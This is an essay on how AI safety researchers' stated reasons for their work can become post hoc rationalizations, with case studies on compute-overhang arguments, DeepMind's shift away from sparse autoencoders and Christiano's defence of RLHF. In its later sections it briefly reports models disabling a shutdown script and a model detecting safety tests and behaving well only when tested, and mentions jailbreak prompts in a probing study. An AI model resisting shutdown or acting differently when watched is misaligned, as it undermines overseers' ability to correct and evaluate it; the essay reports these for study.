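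Suppose an alignment researcher chose a slow theoretical agenda because she expected powerful AI to be 30 years away, and she now expects it in three. If she keeps the same agenda, plans and deadlines, and says the work is also ideal for a three-year horizon, her new belief has probably had little influence on her. Keeping the agenda is weaker evidence of this if switching would be difficult. Lewis allows for personal fit and the difficulty of changing direction, and retraining might take up most of her three years. (Reluctance to abandon past work is a separate problem.) But even someone with good reasons to stay would normally change something, perhaps by publishing earlier or dropping the slowest part of the work.

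In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes a change of belief among safety researchers that should have had consequences like these. The "compute overhang" defence of building AI sooner depended on something else, such as the supply of hardware, holding back later progress. Ngo writes that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself through better software alone. If they are right, speeding up AI brought this rapid self-improvement closer, and the old defence fails. That doesn't make the earlier decisions insincere, because the people who made them didn't yet hold the new belief. The warning sign applies only to people who changed their minds and kept speeding up AI.

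### Being good for both purposes

Many people who mention a second benefit are not claiming their work is best for it. Shah, for instance, did not say his projects were better than anyone else's at building the field or its credibility. Lewis thinks such weaker claims are much less suspicious and often true. He would distrust someone who said a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste, but not someone who said it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse for taste.

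The arithmetic supports him, since the project that was 0.93 standard deviations above the mean on training still beats about 82% of projects, though it falls well short of the best. The best project overall may also not be the best on either merit. In Critch's ratings, computational social choice, the study of how groups can make decisions, scored 7 for helpfulness and 7 for education. No area had a higher total, though some scored higher for helpfulness and others for education. A researcher who values both merits can choose a project like this without claiming that it is the best for both.

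A commenter on Lewis's diet example objected that there are many vegan diets, and one could be best for animals while another was best for the environment. Lewis agreed that convergence is less surprising for a large class of options, but still found it odd that a minority of all diets would be best on four different measures. By the same reasoning, it is easier to believe that interpretability as a whole is best for two purposes than that a single interpretability project is.

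Some benefits also go together because they have the same cause. Another commenter argued that plant foods require less land and water and produce fewer emissions than meat, all because animals use much of their food to move and think instead of growing flesh. This explanation doesn't cover health or taste, so it gives no reason to expect plants to be better on those too. A researcher who claims two benefits can try to give an explanation like this. For example, a working auditing tool could make models safer and give regulators something to require, but that doesn't explain why building it would be the best training for students.

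A project can do a lot for two purposes without being the best for either. One commenter cited a trial in Uganda that paid farmers to conserve their forests and prevented emissions at $0.46 per ton of carbon dioxide. The commenter still thought it would be suspicious if the best ways to reduce poverty were also the best ways to fight climate change, and recommended separate projects for the two goals. Lewis's idea had also led this commenter to put less effort into a crowdfunding project meant to both raise money and do research.

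### Telling insider knowledge from bias

Oliver could reply that people who work in opera understand its effects better than outsiders do, and this would explain why they rate it so highly. If opera people are much more likely than others to say that opera is best for human welfare, that fits either bias or knowledge. Lewis suggests three further checks:

- **Track record.** If insiders know more, they should do better on related questions, for instance by anticipating where expert opinion will move. A research group that claims to know what makes good training could predict how its trainees will do.
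- **Migration.** If the people with the best judgement tend to leave opera for malaria charities, that counts against the opera and against the idea that its supporters have special insight.
- **Order.** If people who met opera first and thought about welfare later are more likely to make Oliver's claim than people who did the reverse, at least one group is probably biased.

The migration and order checks can mislead, as Lewis acknowledges. Far more people have heard of global poverty charities than of work on the far future, so almost everyone who ends up focusing on the far future came to it from global poverty. People would seem to be moving towards the far future even if the arguments for it were bad. In alignment, someone who thinks about training first and decides a project is poor at it will probably never join, so a survey of the project's staff would make the claim look better supported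 than it is. A fair survey would also include people who considered the project and went elsewhere.

People sometimes seem biased because of their role. A commenter who ran Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate, was very uncertain which cause was best, but conference organisers asked her to argue for work on global poverty because of her job. She added that people who keep defending one side can end up believing it more than they should. A researcher who makes the case for her own project to funders every year is in much the same position.

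Another commenter's simpler check is whether the speaker sounds surprised. Someone who has compared many options and found that one is best for two unrelated purposes has learned something remarkable, and should be able to name the runners-up.

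## Unfalsifiable benefits and shifting justifications

Anyone can compare a project with others to check, at least roughly, whether it is the best one for training students. Many claims of indirect impact can't be checked even roughly, because nobody has said what would look different if they were false. A claimed benefit is unfalsifiable if no observation could count against it, or none that the person claiming it would accept. The benefit may still be real, but if every outcome fits the claim, neither a funder nor the researcher can tell from the outcome whether the work did any good.

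### Making a claim that could fail

Suppose Hanna, who studied why a small model can add numbers written as digits but not as words, says that her project raises awareness. This is almost certainly true, because it holds if even one person, such as her supervisor, knows about the project. To make the claim testable, she would have to specify who will change, how, by how much, by when, and compared with what. The table adds these details one at a time.

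| Added | Hanna's claim | What could still excuse a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | The project raises awareness. | One person who has heard of it is enough. |
| Who | It raises awareness among people who write testing standards for AI. | Anyone who opened her email is more aware than before. |
| What changes | They start to require tests of each skill in more than one format. | She can count a single minor body as a success. |
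| How much | At least three of the five standards bodies she briefs require this. | If none of them does, it may be too early to tell. |
| By when | At least three require it by the end of 2028. | If they do, they might have done so anyway. |
| Compared with what | By then, at least two more of these five require it than of five similar bodies she did not brief. | Nothing obvious |

The comparison is usually the hardest part. Hanna could list ten standards bodies and pick five at random to brief, but ten is a small sample. If five of the ten adopted the rule and her briefings made no difference, there would still be about a 10% chance (26 of the 252 possible combinations) that she had briefed at least four of those five. Often there is no second group to compare with, and the best substitute is a forecast made beforehand by someone who knows the field.

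Claims about small chances of very large benefits are harder to test. If Hanna gives her project a 5% chance of changing any standard, she already expects it to fail. Even if 20 independent projects each had a 5% chance, all 20 would fail about 36% of the time. She can instead test earlier steps in her theory of change, such as whether anyone at the standards bodies read her report and could describe the finding a month later. If nobody did, she learns within a month, rather than five years, that the later steps are unlikely to happen.

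In a comment under *What just happened?*, Ngo distinguishes research on the hard parts of alignment from engineering meant to make that research possible, and from building larger models meant to make the engineering possible. People can justify each activity by the one it is meant to enable for years, without anyone checking whether research on the hard parts ever increased.

A promise can also be hard to falsify because it has no date. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) compared a statement by OpenAI to an oil company promising to do an excellent job on climate change at some indefinite point, and pumping oil until then. He worried that even an honest company would be inclined to wait for a final proof "of a sort that will never happen". Nobody can show that such a company has broken its promise, because it never specified what evidence would make it stop.

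### When a new reason is legitimate

A shifting justification replaces a failed reason with a new one while the activity stays the same. If every standards body ignores Hanna's project, she might say that its real value was in training two students. This could be an excuse or a discovery, and philosophers of science have argued about how to tell the two apart for scientific theories.

In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. This was more than an excuse, because it gave other astronomers a place to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune within a degree of where Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. That explanation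 was just as legitimate, because astronomers could look for Vulcan and fail to find it.

The philosopher Karl Popper accepted changes like these but rejected ad hoc ones, which only protect a theory from a result it got wrong. His rule, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, was that an added assumption should make a theory more testable. Le Verrier would have broken this rule if he had said that the planet was too faint for any telescope and disturbed nothing but Uranus.

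Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, extended this to whole research programmes. He thought scientists protect a programme's hard core of beliefs and adjust the less important assumptions around it when something goes wrong. He did not object to these adjustments in themselves. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true, and degenerating if they only explained facts that people already knew.

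For a research agenda, the hard core would be the belief that the work is worth doing, and the claimed routes to impact would be the assumptions around it. The comparison isn't exact, since an agenda is an activity, not a theory, but it gives a usable rule. A new justification is legitimate if it predicts something the old one did not. Hanna already knows that two students worked on her project, so pointing to them predicts nothing. If she says that both will be working in AI safety in two years, and that most students from the lab's other projects won't be, she takes on a new risk of being wrong. She takes on no such risk by saying that the project planted a seed that will matter whenever regulators next revise their standards.

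The standard objection is that a research programme can recover after a period of poor results. In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists then measured chlorine at about 35.5, and for most of a century Prout's supporters had to blame impure samples. A funder who judged the idea by its record in 1890 would have dropped it, but the supporters turned out to be largely right, in a way they hadn't expected. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37.

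Lakatos knew this example well and accepted that degeneration does not prove a programme wrong. Paul Feyerabend replied that calling a programme degenerating was then useless, because if it is reasonable to wait for a recovery, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos answered that people can reasonably stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, but that journals may reject their papers and foundations may refuse to fund them. Likewise, in alignment research, Hanna can carry on in the hope of a recovery, but her funder doesn't have to share that hope. The funder should also remember that historians write much more often about programmes that recovered than about those that didn't.

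### What nineteen routes do to the evidence

A researcher with many possible routes to impact rarely runs out of new justifications. Interpretability, for which Nanda listed 19, is a convenient example. Suppose that a project is worthless, but that each of the 19 routes has a 20% chance of looking plausible for it anyway. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one looks plausible is

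1 − 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.99.

On average, nearly four of the routes would look plausible for worthless work. To bring the chance of even one false success back down to 20%, a critic would have to be so strict that each route had only about a 1.2% chance of looking plausible.

A funder therefore learns almost nothing from the discovery of a plausible route. Suppose each route has a 50% chance of looking plausible if the work is valuable. At least one route is then practically certain to look plausible, compared with a 99% chance if the work is worthless, so a funder who thought the project had a 20% chance of being valuable should still put it at about 20%. If the researcher had instead picked one route in advance and that one had looked plausible, the funder's estimate would rise to about 38%. The funder can also learn from the number of plausible routes, since valuable work would have between nine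 and ten on average.

Nanda noted in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* that some of the routes overlap substantially, so they are not really independent. If the 19 amount to only six separate ideas, the chance that at least one looks plausible falls to 74%, and if either all of them look plausible or none do, it is 20%. The routes can also be interpreted broadly. One reader looked in the list for the idea that people could speed up all the sciences by learning what AI models have discovered about the world, didn't recognise it there, and suggested it as a missing benefit. The reply was that it came under an existing item, on learning a skill from a model instead of deploying it.

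Having several routes can also make an agenda more robust, which is why Nanda likes to have more than one. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of succeeding, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. This calculation uses the same formula as before and also assumes independence. If all five routes depend on the interpretability tools working, they will fail together if the tools don't work, and the extra four add little. A critic who assumes independence to get 99% has to let the defender assume it too.

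The two cases differ in when the researcher brings in the routes and whether any of them ever fails. The reader who suggested the missing benefit also wrote that the whole field of interpretability is a test of Nanda's list, and that some of the theories will fail. Someone who takes that view should be able to say a few years later which ones did. In *What just happened?*, Ngo found Anthropic's effects harder to discuss than those of other companies because its staff give such a wide range of justifications, including promoting alignment, beating OpenAI and beating China. This may only mean that different people in a large company have different reasons. It would be more worrying if one person moved to a new reason each time someone objected to the last.

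### The compute overhang argument

People have defended work that speeds up AI by citing an indirect benefit, a smaller compute overhang. A compute overhang is a large supply of computing power that could suddenly make AI much more capable once somebody found out how to use it. If AI researchers stopped work for ten years while chip makers carried on, for example, the first good idea after the break could run on ten years' worth of extra chips, and AI might become dangerous before anyone had time to react. According to this argument, faster progress now can be safer because it leaves less room for a sudden jump later. Ngo says that people were discussing overhangs by 2008, but only as a background consideration, and only later began using them to justify rapid progress.

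Christiano used the argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) to defend his earlier work on training models from human feedback. Without that work, he wrote, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. He would also prefer the first AI able to transform the world to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because developers already spending $10 billion have less room to scale up quickly.

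He put numbers on the argument later that year in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which defends publishing what language-model agents (programs that pursue a goal by calling a language model repeatedly) can do. Companies were spending billions on larger models, and he argued that if they spent only millions on agents, someone could later produce a jump in capability with a small investment. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because the easy improvements would already have been made, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

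He also thought that a day would be worth more later, since researchers would be able to study dangerous behaviour in the systems themselves and governments would be paying more attention. For technical work, he guessed that a day with very powerful AI was worth about two days in 2023. If g is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day measured in present days, the net gain from speeding up by one day is

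v × g − 1.

The table gives the result for his range of g. The last column doubles v, because he expected the value of time for policy work to double several more times.

| Days given back (g) | Net gain if v = 2 | Net gain if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

His central guesses imply a gain of zero, and he said the sign was ambiguous. He was using the argument to show that publishing does less harm than people feared, and he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety. His claim is much more modest than "faster is safer", but it is also very hard to refute, because almost any course of events would fit a range that includes both a clear loss and a clear gain.

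Other parts of Christiano's case were easier to test. He thought agents were a relatively safe kind of AI because they work in steps that people can follow. In the comments, Habryka predicted that developers would increasingly train agents on whole tasks, which would make their reasoning less readable. Christiano offered to bet on the question, and gave a 50% chance that splitting a task between separate calls to a model would help about as much as letting the model reason step by step. Both predictions could turn out to be wrong. The half-day estimate is harder to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had neglected agents.

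One of Christiano's footnotes limits the argument. If every input to AI progress moved forward by a day, everything would happen a day earlier and no time would be given back, so the average of g over all inputs must be zero. If software and hardware mattered equally, and speeding up software by a day gave back half a day, then speeding up hardware by a day would have to take away half a day. Christiano thought g was probably above zero for software and well below zero for more or better computing hardware. Someone who accepts his version can use it to defend faster work on algorithms, but not making more chips.

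### Altman and the chip factories

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a less guarded claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post on the company's website. He wrote that a slower takeoff seemed more likely if AGI came sooner, "due to less of a compute overhang". (A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to systems far beyond it.) Ngo recalls Altman arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would help for the same reason.

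A year after the post, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make AI chips, and was talking to investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates. Fortune (2024) calculated that this was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, predicted that Altman would not raise that much, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would add to the overhang Altman had said he was worried about. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind, it would be great to hear about it from him.

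Altman's argument depended on chips being scarce, but the plan was to make them plentiful. Putting the new chips to work immediately would do little to prevent an overhang, because a company that discovered a far better algorithm could move its chips over to it. Altman might have changed his mind. The evidence about the plan is weaker than the evidence about the argument, since the $7 trillion figure came from unnamed sources and Altman published the argument under his own name.

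Ngo concluded from the plans that Altman had been lying about his motives. If so, the argument was not a post hoc rationalization, because a rationalization has to be sincere. The public record is not enough to establish what Altman believed in 2023. It does suggest that his support for faster progress did not depend on the argument, because he apparently still wanted faster progress when the plan for achieving it would have made the overhang worse.

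### The limiting factor that nobody has chosen yet

The overhang argument works only if some other constraint holds back later progress. Ngo complains that people choose an input to speed up and assume, often without saying so, that such a constraint will remain. He calls this assumed constraint a "bottleneck of the gaps", after the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. The constraint is always something no safety advocate has yet decided to work on, and fewer candidates remain as they find reasons to work on more things. Safety advocates have defended speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, and some have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers.

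This is a good objection to a community, but it may not apply to any one member of it. One person can consistently think that chips are the bottleneck while another thinks that talent is, and the contradiction appears only when their views are combined. Christiano's footnote avoids this problem by requiring the gains and losses to cancel out. He also often feels that when people describe how much various events sped up AI, their explanations add up to far more than 100% of the variation in the pace of progress. Critics who blame every new product, paper and recruit for a large acceleration make the same kind of accounting mistake as advocates who call every input a bottleneck.

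Ngo also calls the argument unfalsifiable in a sense, because its defenders can always imagine a world that went worse. He proposes treating appeals to such hard-to-judge alternatives as rationalizations by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. A commenter replied that reasoning about alternatives is hard but has no great substitute, and that such a strict norm would rule out too many good plans. It seems fairer to ask what observation would change the person's mind, and to be suspicious only if they can't name one.

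### The best defence, and what would count against it

Ngo's simplest objection is that progress takes time, so doing more now lets people do more later. The best reply in the comments is that speeding up AI would make it more capable on any given date, but the overhang argument is about how fast AI improves after it reaches a given level of capability. That improvement could still be slower, because AI would reach that level sooner, when there were fewer chips.

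Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every two years. If AI can do most AI research four years from now, there will be 4 times as many chips as today to run it on. If that takes eight years, there will be 16 times as many, so four times as many AI researchers could run at once as in the four-year case. This also answers part of Ngo's point about AI improving itself through software alone, since such systems still need chips. The commenter mentioned that someone who is fairly confident this kind of self-improvement will happen had half-seriously proposed to "cull the GPUs", the chips that most AI runs on.

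The example assumes that impressive AI doesn't lead people to build more chips. If early success attracted enough money to double the number of chips every year, there would be 16 times as many after four years, and the advantage of going faster would be gone. The defender who raised the point about capability levels accepted that this could undermine the argument. Another defender replied that the rush to build chips would have come whenever AI became impressive, and would have been faster if it had come later. In that case, the slower world would have four quiet years followed by four years of rush and end up with 64 times as many chips, which would bring the advantage of going faster back to a factor of four.

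So it matters a lot whether a chip rush was coming anyway, and how much the stock of chips would have grown before it started. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. These show that money can flow into hardware very quickly, but not that the investment wouldn't have happened without the earlier work. One commenter who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing now thinks delaying the boom by four years would not have made it much faster, because four more years of ordinary chip improvement would have made little difference. Marks, who defended much of Christiano's other reasoning, also thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

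The argument would be weaker if AI reached a given level of capability when the world had more chips than forecasters had expected for that level before the investment boom. It would also be weaker if progress in a neglected area, such as agents, did not slow down after a burst of investment had used up the easy improvements. Christiano knew that some people expected each acceleration to lead to more, but he thought the ten years before 2023 supported him. The value he places on later time would also be wrong if safety research and regulation did not grow as AI became more dangerous. Researchers could test each of these possibilities against recorded forecasts, although people would still disagree about how much of any difference was due to a particular project.

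It is easier to check what advocates do. Anyone who defends faster progress by appeal to an overhang should be able to name an input that they don't want to speed up, and then act accordingly. Christiano named computing hardware in a footnote. If he later defended a chip factory on the grounds that it would reduce the overhang, his critics could cite that footnote as evidence of inconsistency.

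## Telling an honest change of mind from a rationalization

Someone who replaces a bad reason with a better one can look, from outside, just like someone making excuses. An honest revision is an acknowledged change in the reasons for a piece of work, made in response to evidence or argument and able to change the work. This definition suggests five things that an outsider can look for:

1. a dated record of the old reason
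2. an admission that it failed
3. evidence that arrived before the change
4. work that changed with the reason
5. a cost that the person bore by changing.

Each test is useful only if honest people pass it more often than rationalizers do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of people who honestly change their minds give up something substantial, such as a job, and that only 5% of rationalizers do. An observer who starts at even odds should then be about 86% confident that someone who makes such a sacrifice is honest. If the person makes no sacrifice, confidence falls only to 42%, because most honest people don't make one either. Now suppose that 80% of honest people and 40% of rationalizers admit that the old reason failed. An admission then raises confidence to 67%, and its absence lowers it to 25%. A missing admission can therefore be stronger evidence of rationalization than a missing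 sacrifice.

### How each test works, and how it can mislead

A dated record shows what someone said before they knew how the work would turn out. Without one, people can sincerely misremember their old reasons as resembling their new ones. But the reasons they gave at the time may not have been their real ones. On her dated grant form, for example, Hanna mentioned regulators but not curiosity. If she later admitted that regulators had no use for her findings, anyone reading the form would think her reasons had changed, even though regulators had never been one of them.

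Admitting that a justification is new is informative because the justification would be more persuasive if it seemed to have been the reason all along. The admission is less informative where people admire admissions. Under Ngo's *What just happened?*, which criticises his own past conduct as well as other people's, one commenter suggested that his contrarian views had won him more respect than he had while working at OpenAI. That would mean his admissions weren't purely a sacrifice, though it doesn't make them insincere. People can also easily stage an admission by choosing a harmless mistake. Hanna could say that she had been naive about regulators, sound candid, and ask for the same grant again. An admission is more informative if the person identifies the belief that was wrong and the decisions that depended on it.

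The timing of evidence matters because rationalizations tend to follow a threat to the activity, such as a critic's objection or a funder's departure, while honest revisions follow a reason to believe something different. But one event can provide both a reason to change one's mind and a motive to rationalize. In late 2022, ChatGPT gave alignment researchers new evidence about language models and also made working on them much more prestigious. Some honest changes follow no such event, because the person just thought longer about an old argument.

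If a reason was guiding someone's research, replacing that reason should usually change the research. A sincere person may still carry on as before, because the new reason supports the same project or because changing direction would take years. An insincere person can also make changes, such as rewriting a project's title and introduction or moving to a new topic because funding has moved there. The best evidence of an honest change of mind is therefore a change in the work that the new reason requires and that the person had no other interest in making.

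Sacrifice is hard to fake, because a person who is only protecting their position has no reason to give it up. One of Ngo's standards for people who want to improve the world is that they must sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. He gives Christiano and another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, only some credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, because they exchanged one kind of power for another.

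Jan Kulveit, who works at ACS, a small alignment group in Prague, replied that outsiders notice only some of the sacrifices people make. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ideas that would have made language models more capable, including giving them somewhere to write out their thoughts. They published none of them and worked on theory instead. He says they got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Daniel Kokotajlo became widely known for his integrity after leaving OpenAI and warning about it. Kulveit argued that someone with even better foresight would never have joined OpenAI, and that hardly anyone would have heard of them. Testing people by what they gave up therefore favours those who first acquired something valuable to lose.

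### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is meant to make these lists readable by rewriting each one as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, corresponds to one concept a person would recognise. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

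By early 2025 the team wanted to know whether the tool could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They had tested the tool on detecting when a user asks a model for something harmful, including in kinds of prompt missing from the detector's training data, because they thought the tool would have an advantage on this task.

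The standard method for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. The team expected a probe restricted to a few latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request that the user wanted converted to capital letters rather than answered.

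The prediction failed. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to beat the linear probes. The team then trained the autoencoders on more conversation, in case they had seen too little, but this closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

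The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data, such as formatting differences that gave away which prompts were harmful. Fixing these flaws may have helped the ordinary probes too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team called the probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. It also relied on several projects by other groups and on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), which had appeared as a preprint in February. They too found that simple methods could match the autoencoders, even at spotting poor data.

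That paper isn't fully independent evidence, since two of its five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, were on the DeepMind team. However, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, its authors recall that they had "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results for sparse autoencoders kept disappearing when they looked for a strong enough alternative. People who are rationalizing rarely look for stronger alternatives to the method they favor.

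The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of models and would instead work on problems it thought mattered for making AGI go well, judging progress by proxy tasks. It wrote that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by trying to improve technical scores without knowing what a better score meant. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads the team, said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much".

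The DeepMind team also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at detecting safety tests and had apparently stopped misbehaving in them. When the researchers partly suppressed this ability by subtracting a pattern of activity they had found by comparing just two prompts, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method, which needs far fewer resources. The team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that sparse autoencoders would help with such a task.

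Both failed predictions are less well documented than the results. The team published its expectation about unfamiliar prompts in the same post as the finding that refuted it, and its expectation about test awareness is a guess at what it would have predicted. But people usually misremember in their own favour, and these recollections make the team look worse, which is some reason to believe them.

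The work changed a good deal, but not completely. Three weeks after announcing the new direction, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, another large set of sparse autoencoders and similar tools for outside researchers. This is compatible with the team's position in March, when it predicted that sparse autoencoders would remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and rejected the idea that nobody should work on them. It is hard for outsiders to check how far the team cut back without knowing how its members spent their time.

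### Whether the team's new reason is convenient

The team now chooses problems partly by comparative advantage, meaning what its members can do unusually well compared with other safety researchers. This deserves some suspicion, because a group that failed at its main goal has concluded that its skills suit other important work, which lets everyone stay. The post says that the real question is "how can mech interp researchers have the most impact?" This takes the researchers as given and looks for work that suits them. Someone who started with the most important problems might conclude that some of these people should retrain.

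The list of skills is also very broad. Besides working with a model's internals, it includes investigating odd behaviour in depth and having a scientific mindset, which the team admits is hardly unique to interpretability. If a skill is useful for nearly every project, it gives little reason to choose one project over another.

One of the team's own examples has this problem. Some models had disabled a shutdown script after being told that they would be shut down partway through a set of maths problems. The team investigated one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by reading the reasoning it wrote before acting. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority, and when the researchers told it that shutdown did, it always complied. They never needed to look inside the model. This shows that they were willing to set aside their favourite tools, but it also makes it less obvious why interpretability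 researchers were the right people to do this work.

Still, it would be odd for a team to ignore its skills, because retraining is slow and a person who is excellent at one useful thing may do more good there than as a beginner at something slightly more important. Nanda says the team first lists everything that might help AGI go well, keeps what seems essential, and only then asks what suits interpretability researchers. If the team does work in that order, its skills affect which important problems it takes on, but not which problems it considers important. An outsider could check this if the team published a list of the problems it considered important but left to others because they didn't suit it.

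In the post, the team denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google and says it has a lot of autonomy. This denial is weak evidence, since a team under pressure would probably say the same. Stronger evidence is that people outside the AI companies, including Shlegeris, had been recommending a similar approach, and that the team credits several of them with recommending it first. The case for cutting back on sparse autoencoders also doesn't depend on the team's motives, because anyone can rerun the comparison with linear probes. But no such experiment supports the claim that these researchers should now work on these particular problems.

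### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people like. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, so researchers who had developed it as alignment work had to consider whether they had mainly helped to start a commercial race.

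Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He set out his reasons for doing that work from 2017 to 2020 and said he still stood behind them. Since he was not announcing a change of mind, the question is whether these were his reasons at the time.

His main reason was that RLHF was a necessary first step. He was more interested in methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human. These methods all require a model to learn from expensive human judgments, and he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work and then find out where it failed.

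The older record supports this fairly well. Christiano dates his first post on the subject to 2015. In a 2016 essay on "prosaic AI alignment", he argued that researchers could do useful work on systems built with existing techniques, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, presented better communication of human goals as a step towards safer systems. It also stressed that its method needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, which fits his memory that cost was the main objection.

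That paper doesn't mention the worry, raised in the 2023 post, that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt later. But Christiano doesn't claim that this worry was why he took up the work. He raises it to answer critics who say the work did harm. Answering a later objection with a new argument isn't post hoc rationalization, although the argument may still be bad.

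Habryka's reply concerned a different part of the defence. Christiano had written that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' profits yet, and that the more important it became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. Habryka said he had argued for two years with people who worked on RLHF, and that they had instead told him it would have little commercial effect and might well not happen without them. He remembered Christiano making the point about commercial effects, but said he might have the details wrong.

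If Habryka remembers correctly, some advocates switched from saying that nobody else would do the work to saying that somebody was bound to. The first claim is tempting when discussing benefits, and the second when discussing harms. Christiano answered that his own position had not changed. He had always thought that RLHF would arrive sooner or later, and that his work was valuable because it brought RLHF early enough to start on the next step. These views are consistent if RLHF was useful to safety researchers before it was useful to companies. Companies would then have developed it anyway by the time they needed it, so his work would have given safety research a head start without bringing products forward much.

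Habryka doubted that companies would have developed RLHF in time. The only company besides OpenAI that he knew had a working RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano expected that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done the same thing or something equally good without Christiano's involvement. Habryka was unimpressed by this example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had warned him about the commercial effects.

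### A few days, a few weeks or a few months

In a footnote added long after the post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

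In the comments, Christiano and Habryka argued about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka compared it to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI spending, which Habryka put at $200 to $500 billion a year. Against that total, Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5%. He estimated that powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

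Much of the remaining gap came from Habryka's beliefs that this money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and that ChatGPT might have had a much larger effect on competition between companies. He and Christiano also disagreed about how much credit RLHF deserved for ChatGPT's success. Christiano's figure of a few days covers only one person's contribution, so it doesn't contradict even the higher estimate for ChatGPT.

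In his defence, Christiano admits that his schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic. He had hoped to have a first version of one of the more advanced methods by the end of 2018. He had also expected methods such as debate to give interesting results with fairly small language models, but underestimated the size they would need by a factor of about 100. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and done something else in the meantime. He also acknowledged that most of his case depends on the belief that this whole approach to alignment can work.

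### Ngo's criticism three years later

In *What just happened?*, Ngo gave Christiano some credit for writing the post at all, but found it defensive. He complained that the original version defended RLHF without mentioning ChatGPT, which had just become the method's most visible product. He also thought it left out important evidence. Christiano claimed that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. But he had co-authored OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of an imitation-trained model more than 100 times larger.

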